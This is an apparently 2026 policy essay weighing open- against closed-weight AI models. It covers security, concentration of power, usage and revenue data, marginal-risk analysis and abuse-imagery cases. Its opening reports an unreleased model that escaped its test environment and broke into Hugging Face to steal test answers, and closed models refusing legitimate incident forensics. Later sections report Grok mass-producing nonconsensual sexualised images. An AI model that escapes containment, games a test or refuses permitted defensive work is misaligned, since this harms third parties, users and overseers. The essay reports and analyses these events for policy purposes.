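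The company's own AI monitoring detected the intrusion. Its staff then wanted to use language models to reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests.

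The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and no attack data or stolen credentials left the company. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes a later post in which Hugging Face identified the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable and said they had refused much of the work.

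Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that the model was its own. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking ability with the safeguards switched off. The model escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. It was a closed model, so keeping its weights private hadn't prevented the attack.

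Willison, an independent software developer, calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to give everyone those capabilities. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, cited the episode to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle.

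The company's disclosure doesn't support Sacks's conclusion. In it, the company says the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model they can run themselves chosen and checked before an attack.

### Trusted access for defenders

A provider can't tell from attack code alone why someone has submitted it, but it can find out who the customer is. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could prepare their defences. With this kind of access, Hugging Face might have completed its analysis on a stronger model than GLM-5.2.

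However, it would have needed the account before the attack, and would still have had to send its log, including references to stolen credentials, to another company. Access could also disappear at a bad moment, as it did for users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A hospital or a volunteer software project may never pass the vetting, but it may also lack the hardware to run a large open model.

Trusted access would probably meet most of the need at a company like Hugging Face, with an open model as a backup, which doesn't have to be the newest one. GLM-5.2 is already public and was good enough to analyse an attack by an unreleased OpenAI model, so limiting future releases would harm defenders little at first, but more as attackers' methods improved.

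Ngo suggested a compromise for open models that catch up with the frontier. The law would require a fixed waiting period before release, during which people could use the model to improve their defences. Z.ai has tried something similar voluntarily, publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners. Two weeks is enough to find and repair some software flaws, but it would do very little to address Amodei's worry that defence against a pandemic takes years.

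### Where restricted use would go

Restrictions could also push people towards less supervised or less careful sources of AI. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that this will happen if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects some users to obtain models through informal channels and others to turn to providers outside Western regulation. Countries that can't train their own models would also become more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

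His evidence comes from other kinds of restriction. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but they don't show how many people comply. Copying a model file is also much easier than smuggling chips.

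It is also unclear how much supervision a restriction would remove. Someone who runs an open model at home is already unsupervised, and would become easier to monitor if a restriction pushed them to a closed service. The argument is stronger for people who now get their models from Hugging Face or run them on a rented server, where a company can remove a dangerous version or investigate a customer. If they moved to private file-sharing or a foreign host, Western authorities would see less.

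Gomes himself thinks restrictions would drive fewer people away if governments also offered monitored cloud services and subsidised access. He would rather keep weights open and put the controls in the chips, which could verify what they were running and limit unapproved work. This would take years, because the chips already in use lack these controls, and it would reduce the privacy that attracts many people to open models.

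Hedlin argues that if the United States banned open models, Chinese ones would spread through the rest of the world with whatever safeguards their developers chose. He wants American companies to compete with safer open models instead, since the United States leads in safety research and has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. It could share its safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

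To pay for this, Hedlin suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars in advance to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He also wants some government agencies to favour open models when they buy AI, and encourages closed developers to sell the right to train open models on their outputs.

Safer American models might protect ordinary users, who would get better safeguards without looking for them, but they would do much less to stop a terrorist, who could still download the least restricted model available. Hedlin's point about diplomacy is more persuasive. If the United States and China both publish leading open models, both would have to give something up under a safety agreement, and China would have less reason to suspect that American proposals were meant to cripple its industry.

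## Whether open weights reduce the power of a few firms

Gomes's worry about countries that depend on foreign cloud companies is part of a broader argument that if anyone can download a capable model, a handful of companies can't control a technology that everyone else needs. Some people in both the ethics and safety camps believe this. But some of the strongest objections come from the ethics camp, even though its members distrust the big technology companies as much as anyone.

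### Why openness might spread power

The present-harm version of the argument is that open weights reduce dependence on large companies. A school or ministry that builds on a closed model has to accept its owner's prices and rules. If it downloads open weights instead, it can keep its data in-house and adapt the model to people the large companies neglect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. In East Africa, farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run offline on a phone.

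A third example is a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. This case differs from the others because the Swiss could train their own model instead of relying on a company's. Most countries and nearly all communities depend on what others publish. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) argues that the most widely used open models will therefore determine which languages software handles well and which cultural assumptions it contains.

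In the catastrophic-risk version, the danger is that one company or government alone controls AI far stronger than anyone else's. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a form of this argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyber attacks or build biological weapons, and he understands why this makes people want to centralise access. But he thinks centralising access would let a few private companies decide who may do research at the frontier and on what.

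Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which the company could quietly worsen a model's answers when a customer seemed to be using them to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. He criticizes the company for assuming the decision was its own to make, and adds that "good intentions are not a governance system". But he doesn't want openness at all costs. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could work on frontier-scale computers without joining a private company.

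### Transparency, reuse and extension

Widder, Whittaker and West published the best-known reply from the ethics camp in *Nature* in 2024. They accept that openness provides three benefits, which advocates tend to treat as one.

- **Transparency** lets outsiders examine how a system works and what went into it.
- **Reusability** lets people other than the developer run the finished model for their own purposes.
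- **Extensibility** lets them build on it, for instance by fine-tuning it.

Releasing only a model's weights helps reuse and extension much more than transparency, because companies usually keep the training data secret. A company could therefore call its model open without disclosing what it was trained on.

Widder and colleagues argue that even a model that offers all three leaves most of the industry unchanged. Training a rival model takes data, computing power and a great deal of human labour, and a few large companies control most of these. The researchers point out that large technology companies co-opted many earlier open-source software projects, and they think companies often use talk of openness in ways that increase their power.

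Whittaker (2026) repeated the argument in *Open Source*, an interview for the AI Now Institute. She is president of Signal, a messaging service that uses a small open model to find faces in photographs so that users can blur them. She does not object to inspecting a model, running it on one's own premises or adapting it, but she rejects the inference that these benefits shift power. Besides data, labour and infrastructure, she names distribution networks and the ability to set technical standards as sources of large firms' power. A start-up that downloads an excellent model still has to find customers, while Microsoft can put an assistant in software that offices already use.

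Scott (2026), writing in Truthout, points to the workers who label, clean and translate data, many of them in poorer countries. Publishing the weights doesn't give them a share of the model or a say in its use, and it doesn't reveal how the developer treated them. Scott also argues that openness may strengthen institutions that are already powerful. A police agency with a data centre and millions of personal records can do more with a free model than the people whose records it holds.

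This critique sets a demanding test, since a company can stay just as large and still have less power over customers who can leave. The ministry and the Māori broadcaster mostly want to be able to leave. Whittaker's objection is much more damaging to Konwinski's goal of letting outsiders work at the frontier. Konwinski seems to accept much of it, since he asks for computers and money as well as published models.

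### Whose models people download

Downloads are one way to measure whether openness has moved power away from large companies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download of a model per user per day. For many comparisons, it also excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software downloads some of these automatically without anyone using them.

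Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. After Stable Diffusion came out, thousands of people began to publish adapters and modified versions. In a sample of popular models, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%.

Some of these independent developers only repackage other people's work. In the last year of the data, the largest share of downloads of models less than a year old (16.4%) went to a community that converts models into formats that run well on ordinary computers. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6%. Someone who compresses a DeepSeek model makes it more useful but still depends on DeepSeek for the next one. Longpre and colleagues therefore also calculated shares by crediting downloads to the original model's developer. Even then, developers outside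 the top 20 went from about 20% of downloads to more than half, so repackaging alone does not explain the spread.

Downloads became more concentrated again in 2025, this time around Chinese companies, partly reversing an earlier decline in concentration. China's share of downloads of recent models reached 17.1%, compared with 15.8% for the United States. DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, together accounted for 14%.

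*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found a much larger Chinese lead. It covered about 1,500 prominent language models, excluding image generators, and credited each model to its developer's home country. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, about 56% of the total. In February, Qwen had more than twice as many downloads as the next eight major developers combined. It was also the base for 69% of new fine-tuned versions and adapters.

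Earlier leaders among open developers lost their lead, though Qwen's position now looks like a new monopoly. The French company Mistral supplied the base for 57% of new versions in December 2023. Meta reached 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. A dominant open developer also has less power over existing users than a dominant closed one, because users can keep their copies, as people who built on Llama did when Meta fell behind. Its power is over future models, including whether it releases another free one.

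### The 20% and 4% figures

Open models' share of revenue is much smaller than their share of usage. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), citing Mozilla, reports that they account for 20% of usage and 4% of revenue. Mozilla's announcement of its July 2026 report gives the same revenue share but puts usage at roughly a third.

The 20% and 4% figures match an earlier measurement by Nagle and Yue (2025) in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. They studied OpenRouter, which lets customers send requests to many companies' models and handles about 1% of the market. Their data end in September 2025, so both figures are out of date for 2026. Vercel, which runs a similar service, has published newer figures.

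| Service and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | About 20% | About 4% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Just under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | Nearly 9% |

The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the April and July figures come from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that the open share of tokens reached 56% in August.

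These customers aren't typical, because they chose a service that makes it easy to switch between models. The data also leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that in July only 6.1% of the businesses buying AI through the payments company Ramp paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. But models running on a user's own machine don't show up on any bill, so all these sources miss some open use.

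The 4% share of revenue also doesn't show that open models have little effect. If they supply 20% of the tokens for 4% of the money, a token from a closed model costs six times as much on average. One would expect a low share of revenue when a product is cheap and its users keep the savings. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open models limit what everyone else can charge even if they never win much of the market.

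Evidence for such a limit is mixed. The open share of Vercel's tokens nearly tripled between April and June, but the leading closed models didn't get cheaper, and in June their price per token rose by about 12%. Nagle and Yue found that many OpenRouter customers stayed with a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on standard tests. They estimated that switching would have saved buyers across the market $24.8 billion in 2025. Those customers may have had good reasons to stay, such as reliability or the cost of rebuilding their software, which the tests don't measure. Whatever their reasons, publishing a model's weights could not remove them, which is close to Whittaker's point about distribution.

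Revenue also pays for the chips and researchers behind the next model, and it has become more concentrated. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) describes a September survey of 400 decision-makers at American companies, commissioned by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and investor in Anthropic. The three largest American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, took 69% of business spending on AI in 2026, up from 50% a year before. Their share rose even though the number of tokens that businesses got from open models grew 22.5-fold over the same year, almost twice the growth of closed ones.

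Customers seem to use closed models for high-value tasks and open models for cheap, high-volume ones. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, reached this conclusion. On Vercel in June, Anthropic took at least 72% of spending on coding agents and on agents for back-office work, where mistakes are expensive.

Menlo put China's share of American businesses' spending on open models at 89%, with 61% going to Moonshot AI's Kimi models alone. Qwen is far ahead in downloads but got only 3% of the spending. Its most popular models are small ones that people can run themselves, so downloads are a poor guide to spending. A Chinese alternative helps a government that fears American dominance, but it helps less if that government would rather depend on neither country.

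### What the largest models need

Most people who are free to download the largest open models lack the hardware to run them. Even if heavily compressed to half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Holding them would take 18 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, and answering questions would take more memory. The median model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had 406 million weights, about one seven-thousandth as many as Kimi K3. The mean was 20.8 billion, because a few users with powerful hardware downloaded very large models.

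The choice of models between these extremes is improving. In October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-weight model that runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Patience. In September, Mozilla found that the best model that fitted on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader on a widely used index, and the best that fitted on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. Many organisations would accept these lower scores for routine work.

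In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, but only 51% had put one into a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. Developers cited the cost of computing more often than any other obstacle, at 27%. Mozilla attributes this gap more to missing tools and support than to budgets, since large companies were hardly more likely than small ones to get an open model into production.

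An organisation that can't run a model itself can rent one. Openness changes this market because any cloud company may offer the same weights, and Nagle and Yue found that competition among these hosts keeps prices low. Customers can also switch hosts and keep the same model. But the hosts mostly buy their chips from Nvidia, and three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate cloud computing. Training a model further often depends on another organisation too. Menlo found that only 10% of developers who work with AI did this in 2026, up from 6%, and 91% of those relied on an outside partner.

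For the catastrophic-risk version, computing power matters even more than price. If a company and a university hold the same weights but the company has a thousand times as many processors, it can run about a thousand times as many copies at once and use them for research, hacking or designing a better model. In practice, leading companies also have better weights, since open models trail the best closed ones by some months. Open weights therefore give everyone else access to more capable models without limiting what the leading company can do.

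That minimum may still be valuable, because a rival government or a group of independent scientists would be better off with a model a few months behind the frontier than with none. But it doesn't prevent the secret state programme that Amodei fears most. It also depends on a few companies' willingness to keep giving their work away. If Beijing told Chinese developers to stop, the models already released would remain, but most new open models near the frontier would stop appearing.

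### Who profits from each position

Closed developers gain from restrictions on open models. Anthropic took 61% of all spending on Vercel's service in June, and every customer who moves to Kimi or DeepSeek costs it money. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses the company of opposing a ban while asking for rules that would remove what makes open models good. Scott argues that, with safety rules in general, the largest companies can afford expensive tests and reports, but some universities and small developers can't.

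Chip and cloud companies also gain from free models, because a business that pays nothing for the model has more left to spend on running it. Nvidia organised the industry letter of July 2026 in support of open weights, and the big cloud companies were among those who signed. Masnick, who is sympathetic to the letter, quotes its claim that competition keeps the benefits of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Another claim in the letter is that open weights create rivalry in chips. That would cost Nvidia more than any other part of the argument if it were true, but nothing in the data on downloads or revenue supports it.

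Financial interests don't predict positions very well. Google sells access to closed models and rents out computers that run open ones, so it can profit either way. Meta released a closed frontier model in October and published Muse Spark Open three days later. Scott is hostile to both sides of the industry but says that employers' profits don't fully explain the fears of employees at frontier companies. Some people argue against their financial interests, and others, such as Whittaker, have no significant stake, since Signal would make no more money if she turned out to be right.

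People with a stake in the debate can still be right. Whether a model helps someone grow a virus doesn't depend on Anthropic's revenue, and a clinic that runs its own model keeps its records private regardless of Nvidia's chip sales. Discounting everyone with a stake would also leave almost no evidence to discuss. Nagle is chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and several of the researchers behind the download study work for Hugging Face. A motive is a good reason to check what someone has left out, but it is not a substitute for checking. The letter, for example, omits who dominates the chip market.

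### What would settle it

Better figures on use would help assess the present-harm version of the argument. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls the existing measurements "incredibly imprecise". Amazon and Microsoft probably run open models on a large scale but don't disclose what share of their business this represents. Fireworks, a start-up that hosts open models, says it processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day on versions adapted for particular customers, which suggests that this kind of adaptation may be growing faster than the surveys show. Regulators could require large cloud companies to report such figures by model and by type of customer.

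To tell whether customers are less dependent, one would need to know not only volume but also what they do when a supplier fails them. The US export-control order created a natural experiment in June 2026 by keeping Claude Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. In Fable 5's first four days, customers of Vercel's service had sent it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. Openness gave these customers a real alternative if many of them moved to an open model and finished their work, but not if nearly all of them went back to Opus or switched to OpenAI. Vercel presumably has the records to find out, but its published totals don't track individual customers.

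The argument about languages and public services needs different evidence. Researchers would have to compare clinics or schools that use open models with similar ones that buy a closed service, and see which got better results, kept control of their data and could still afford the system after a few years. Özcan and colleagues note that few studies examine what advanced open models contribute to the economy.

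The catastrophic-risk version depends mainly on the gap between the best open model and the best model inside any company, released or not, and on each developer's share of the world's computing power. Open weights would be a serious check on the leaders if the gap stayed at a few months and computing power became more evenly spread, but a much weaker one if companies began to use private models to build better ones and the gap grew. Outsiders can estimate the number of chips from sales and the size of data centres, but only the companies know how good their unreleased models are.

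## How much harm openness adds

A government that wants to spread power over AI still has to weigh that aim against the harm open releases do. Counting every crime that people commit with an open model would overstate the harm, because some of the offenders would otherwise have used a closed model, older software or a search engine. Researchers therefore try to estimate marginal risk, which is the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it. (Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possibilities.)

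*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a method for estimating how much harm openness adds. Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which gave them a reason to find the added harm small. The paper still found that the added harm was considerable for abuse imagery.

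### The six steps

The method is an adaptation of threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out how someone might attack a system. The analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out, with what resources and by what means.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
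3. List the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the addition, perhaps with new tools.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The fourth step depends heavily on whether the analyst compares an open release with the world as it is or with a release of the same model as a closed service. In the second case, the analyst also has to check how well the closed service's safeguards work, since people get past those too.

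Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and judged six incomplete. Seger and colleagues' 2023 analysis of cyber attacks, for example, described the threat but didn't establish the existing risk or give evidence of what open models would add to it. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, an incomplete study may still be right about the danger. But it can't show by itself that openness increases that danger.

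### What the method found in 2024

Faked sexual images of real people were already a substantial risk before open models. People had long made them with Photoshop, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models let people fine-tune a generator on one person, after which someone with no expertise could make as many pictures of her as they liked, and there were documented victims. Defence looked hard because the models could run on a phone or a laptop and it was too late to stop them spreading. Kapoor and colleagues still thought a crackdown on versions tailored to non-consensual intimate imagery was feasible and warranted.

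For cyber attacks, the researchers looked only at the automated search for software flaws, and said that writing malware would need its own analysis. They concluded that the marginal risk from open models was low. Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and defenders could use the same tools to find the flaws first. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated this search with open models. A closed service might not stop such criminals either, since its owner can't easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from a company checking its own software.

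They didn't work through all six steps for biology, but they doubted the existing evidence. Open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so could the internet. Two studies from early 2024 had found that language models didn't give people significantly better access to the information needed for an attack than the internet alone. Information might not be the main obstacle if the difficult part is the laboratory work.

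### What later evidence has changed

The finding on abuse imagery has held up. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation still find that offenders on dark web forums prefer open models, and the foundation's counts suggest that the problem has since spread from still images to video.

The finding on cyber attacks is out of date. Open models can now break into small simulated company networks, which none could do in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues said their conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. That assumption has held only in part. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, but closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate an attack on its machines.

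Evidence of real attacks has also grown. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' security analyses, criminals and groups associated with states use AI tools in cyber operations. But a company sees mainly what happens on its own service, so these analyses reveal little about attackers who run open models on their own computers. The marginal risk is probably no longer low, though nobody seems to have measured it outside a test.

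In biology, the two reassuring studies tested models that are now obsolete, and current open models outscore human experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. It is uncertain, however, whether a lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to misuse. Özcan and colleagues note that there has been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warn against treating this as evidence of safety. If open models caused a 1% chance of a deliberate pandemic each year, there would still be a 97% chance of three years passing without one, so three years without a pandemic would be little evidence that the risk is absent.

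Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the alternatives. They add that even a good comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, so they want developers to agree in advance on events that would trigger a new assessment.

### How small increments accumulate

In a hypothetical example, a certain kind of attack happens 1,000 times a year, and the release of an open model raises the number to 1,050. The marginal risk is 50 attacks a year, or 5%, which a regulator might well accept in return for the benefits. Then nine more models come out, and each raises the number by 5% from the previous level. After all ten releases, there are 1,000 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 1,629, attacks a year, an increase of 63%. The tenth model added about 78 of these, but its developer can still accurately put its marginal risk at 5%.

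The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this pattern. Developers make the problem worse when they compare a new model only with other open models, as Reflection did for Beam, because each published model then becomes part of the baseline for the next.

A regulator could avoid this by measuring every release against a fixed starting year. If the limit were 10% above the original 1,000 attacks, the first release would pass, and the second would fail because it would bring the total to about 1,103. But this rule penalizes the second developer, whose model did no more harm than the first, and encourages developers to publish early, before others use up the allowance.

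The 63% figure depends on the increases multiplying. If attackers switch from an old model to a new one that does the same job, the new release adds nothing. Increases are more likely to accumulate when each model has a new ability or is cheap enough for a new group of people to use. Better defences could also bring the figure back down between releases.

The estimate also depends on what competitors do. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model in three months, the first developer's release adds only three months of extra attacks, or about 12. The rival can make the same argument about whoever comes next. Each would be right about its own release, but if they all held back, there would be 50 fewer attacks a year. Marginal risk is therefore a better guide for a single developer than for a government whose rules apply to every developer.

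### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1

The image generators people most often blame for abuse imagery were open, but they had other faults. Kamachee and colleagues compare two that came out four months apart.

In April 2022, OpenAI released DALL·E 2, which could turn a short description into a roughly photorealistic picture. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers. The company reported filtering sexual material out of the training data, blocking explicit requests and the names of celebrities, and checking the finished images. Users had to register, and OpenAI could suspend them. Researchers later got some explicit images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 to make non-consensual intimate images of particular people on a large scale.

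Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 1 in August 2022. It had trained the model on lightly filtered web data that included pornography and, as Thiel later discovered, child abuse material. The release came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit images, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off. The company had run a beta test, but did not report checking whether people could use the model to make NCII.

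At first, people who misused Stable Diffusion mostly made pictures of celebrities. That changed after September 2022, when a technique called DreamBooth made it possible to teach an image generator a new face from three to five photographs. Other users added simple interfaces and versions trained on pornography, and within months communities were making nonconsensual images. None of these additions needed Stability AI's approval, and outsiders could not have made them to DALL·E 2.

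### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Its weights were closed. It had an account on X that anyone could ask to edit a photograph, and in late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. It posted the results in public. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

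Several groups tried to count the sexualized images Grok made. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that Musk had sued in 2023. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives more of CCDH's figures. The European non-profit AI Forensics published a count in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin studied users' requests, according to The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X*.

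| Who counted | Material examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | People in sexual positions, in revealing clothes or covered in suggestive fluids | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
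| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53%, with women making up 81% of these |
| Trinity College Dublin | About 500 posts | Requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothes removed or added | Nearly three-quarters |

The New York Times used one AI model to find images with women in them and another to decide which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH counted swimwear as revealing clothing, so its estimate of 3 million includes pictures of people in ordinary swimwear. Neither estimate measures how many images were nonconsensual, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. The Dublin figure comes closest to measuring consent, but it is based on a small number of requests, some of which Grok may not have fulfilled.

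CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the estimate is based on only 101 cases, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if every image was classified correctly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but CCDH used a broader definition, so some of the images may not meet the legal one.

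Different definitions can change the numbers a lot. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour, while CCDH's total works out at an average of more than 11,000 an hour over 11 days. Even the lowest of these estimates is very large. By comparison, one of the largest older forums for fake images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. This comparison is rough because videos take more work than edited photographs and the forum had collected them over a longer period.

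On 8 January, X limited image generation on the social network to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week, X said that nobody could ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Grok then mostly ignored requests for pictures of people in bikinis but still produced ones of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the new limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website.

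Governments reacted quickly at first. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia said they would block Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. But on 19 January, Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described Grok as still operating in the United States with little government intervention.

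The European and British investigations have been slow. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that by mid-October, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had only just reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law. The same article, citing Reuters, says investigators found Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users stated that the subjects had not consented. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle points out that X had filed three annual risk reports, as EU law requires, without assessing Grok in any of them. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

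### What the three cases can show

Grok proves that abuse on a huge scale doesn't require open weights. DALL·E 2 is some evidence that a closed service with filtered data and strict limits can avoid most of it. Neither case shows how much of the harm from Stable Diffusion 1 was due to its openness, because that model differed from DALL·E 2 in training data as well as access. The data probably mattered a lot, since people made far less sexual material with Stable Diffusion 2, which was also open but trained on filtered data.

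Grok differs from both in even more ways. It was built on better technology, it posted its pictures straight to a social network, and the network's owner advertised the feature himself. Nobody can work out the separate effect of each difference, because there are only three cases and they differ in at least five ways.

The cases show more clearly what an owner can do once abuse begins. X cut the number of images within days by changing who could use the feature. Stability AI could not restrict access this way after it released its model's weights in August 2022. X could stop the abuse because it had kept its weights closed, but it acted late and left gaps.

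Grok also makes marginal risk harder to calculate. If a popular closed service undresses people in images on request, an open model that does the same adds less harm, even though it is no safer. Lax rules for closed services can therefore make open releases look more acceptable. The baseline can also change quickly. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found that Grok's video generator accounted for a smaller share of sexual content on Reddit than of other content, unlike the leading open video models. A change to one feature of a closed service made that result out of date within two months.

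### Why the same method can divide each group

The six steps can lead one person to support restricting some models and publishing others. An adapter trained on a classmate's photographs gives its users an ability they didn't have, and society loses almost nothing if it is removed. A small language model for a minority language adds hardly any danger, because anyone who wants to misuse a language model can already download a better one. Kapoor and colleagues are likewise optimistic about open models in general, but want action against those designed to make non-consensual intimate imagery.

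Much of the disagreement among present-harm researchers could therefore come from having different models in mind. But they do disagree about a model like Stable Diffusion 1.5, which helps both auditors and offenders. The method can't settle that disagreement because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it estimates the added risk without weighing it against the benefits of release.

Catastrophic-risk researchers disagree partly about which harms to include. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly leave out AI takeover scenarios. A researcher who worries mostly about engineered pandemics can work within that limit and still conclude that a capable open model adds risk. Someone who shares Greenblatt's fear of a takeover can't accept the omission, and might even conclude that a release reduces risk on balance if it helped safety research enough.

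People in both groups also disagree about what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider further measures once research has reduced the uncertainty and shown that the added risk is significant. This places the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is sensible for harms that start small and leave time to respond but dangerous if the first clear evidence could be a pandemic.

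Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report's writing group included Kapoor and Bommasani as well as Seger and Casper, so people with quite different instincts about openness can at least agree on how to describe the problem.

### What would settle the question

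For abuse imagery, researchers need to know how many people become victims and which models the offenders used. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) approached the first question by searching 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members who were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Manipulated images of only eight were online at the time. For others, the search found a page linking the politician's portrait to an undressing app, or an old search result whose content may have disappeared or never existed.

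If researchers repeated such a search every few months, they could see whether the number of victims rose after a major open release or fell after a platform removed harmful models. They would also need to identify the generator behind each image and search for private individuals as well as politicians. X's restrictions of 8 January were a chance to test whether people who lose access to a closed service give up or move to open models. But outsiders need platform data for this work, and X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into nonconsensual images on the network, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*.

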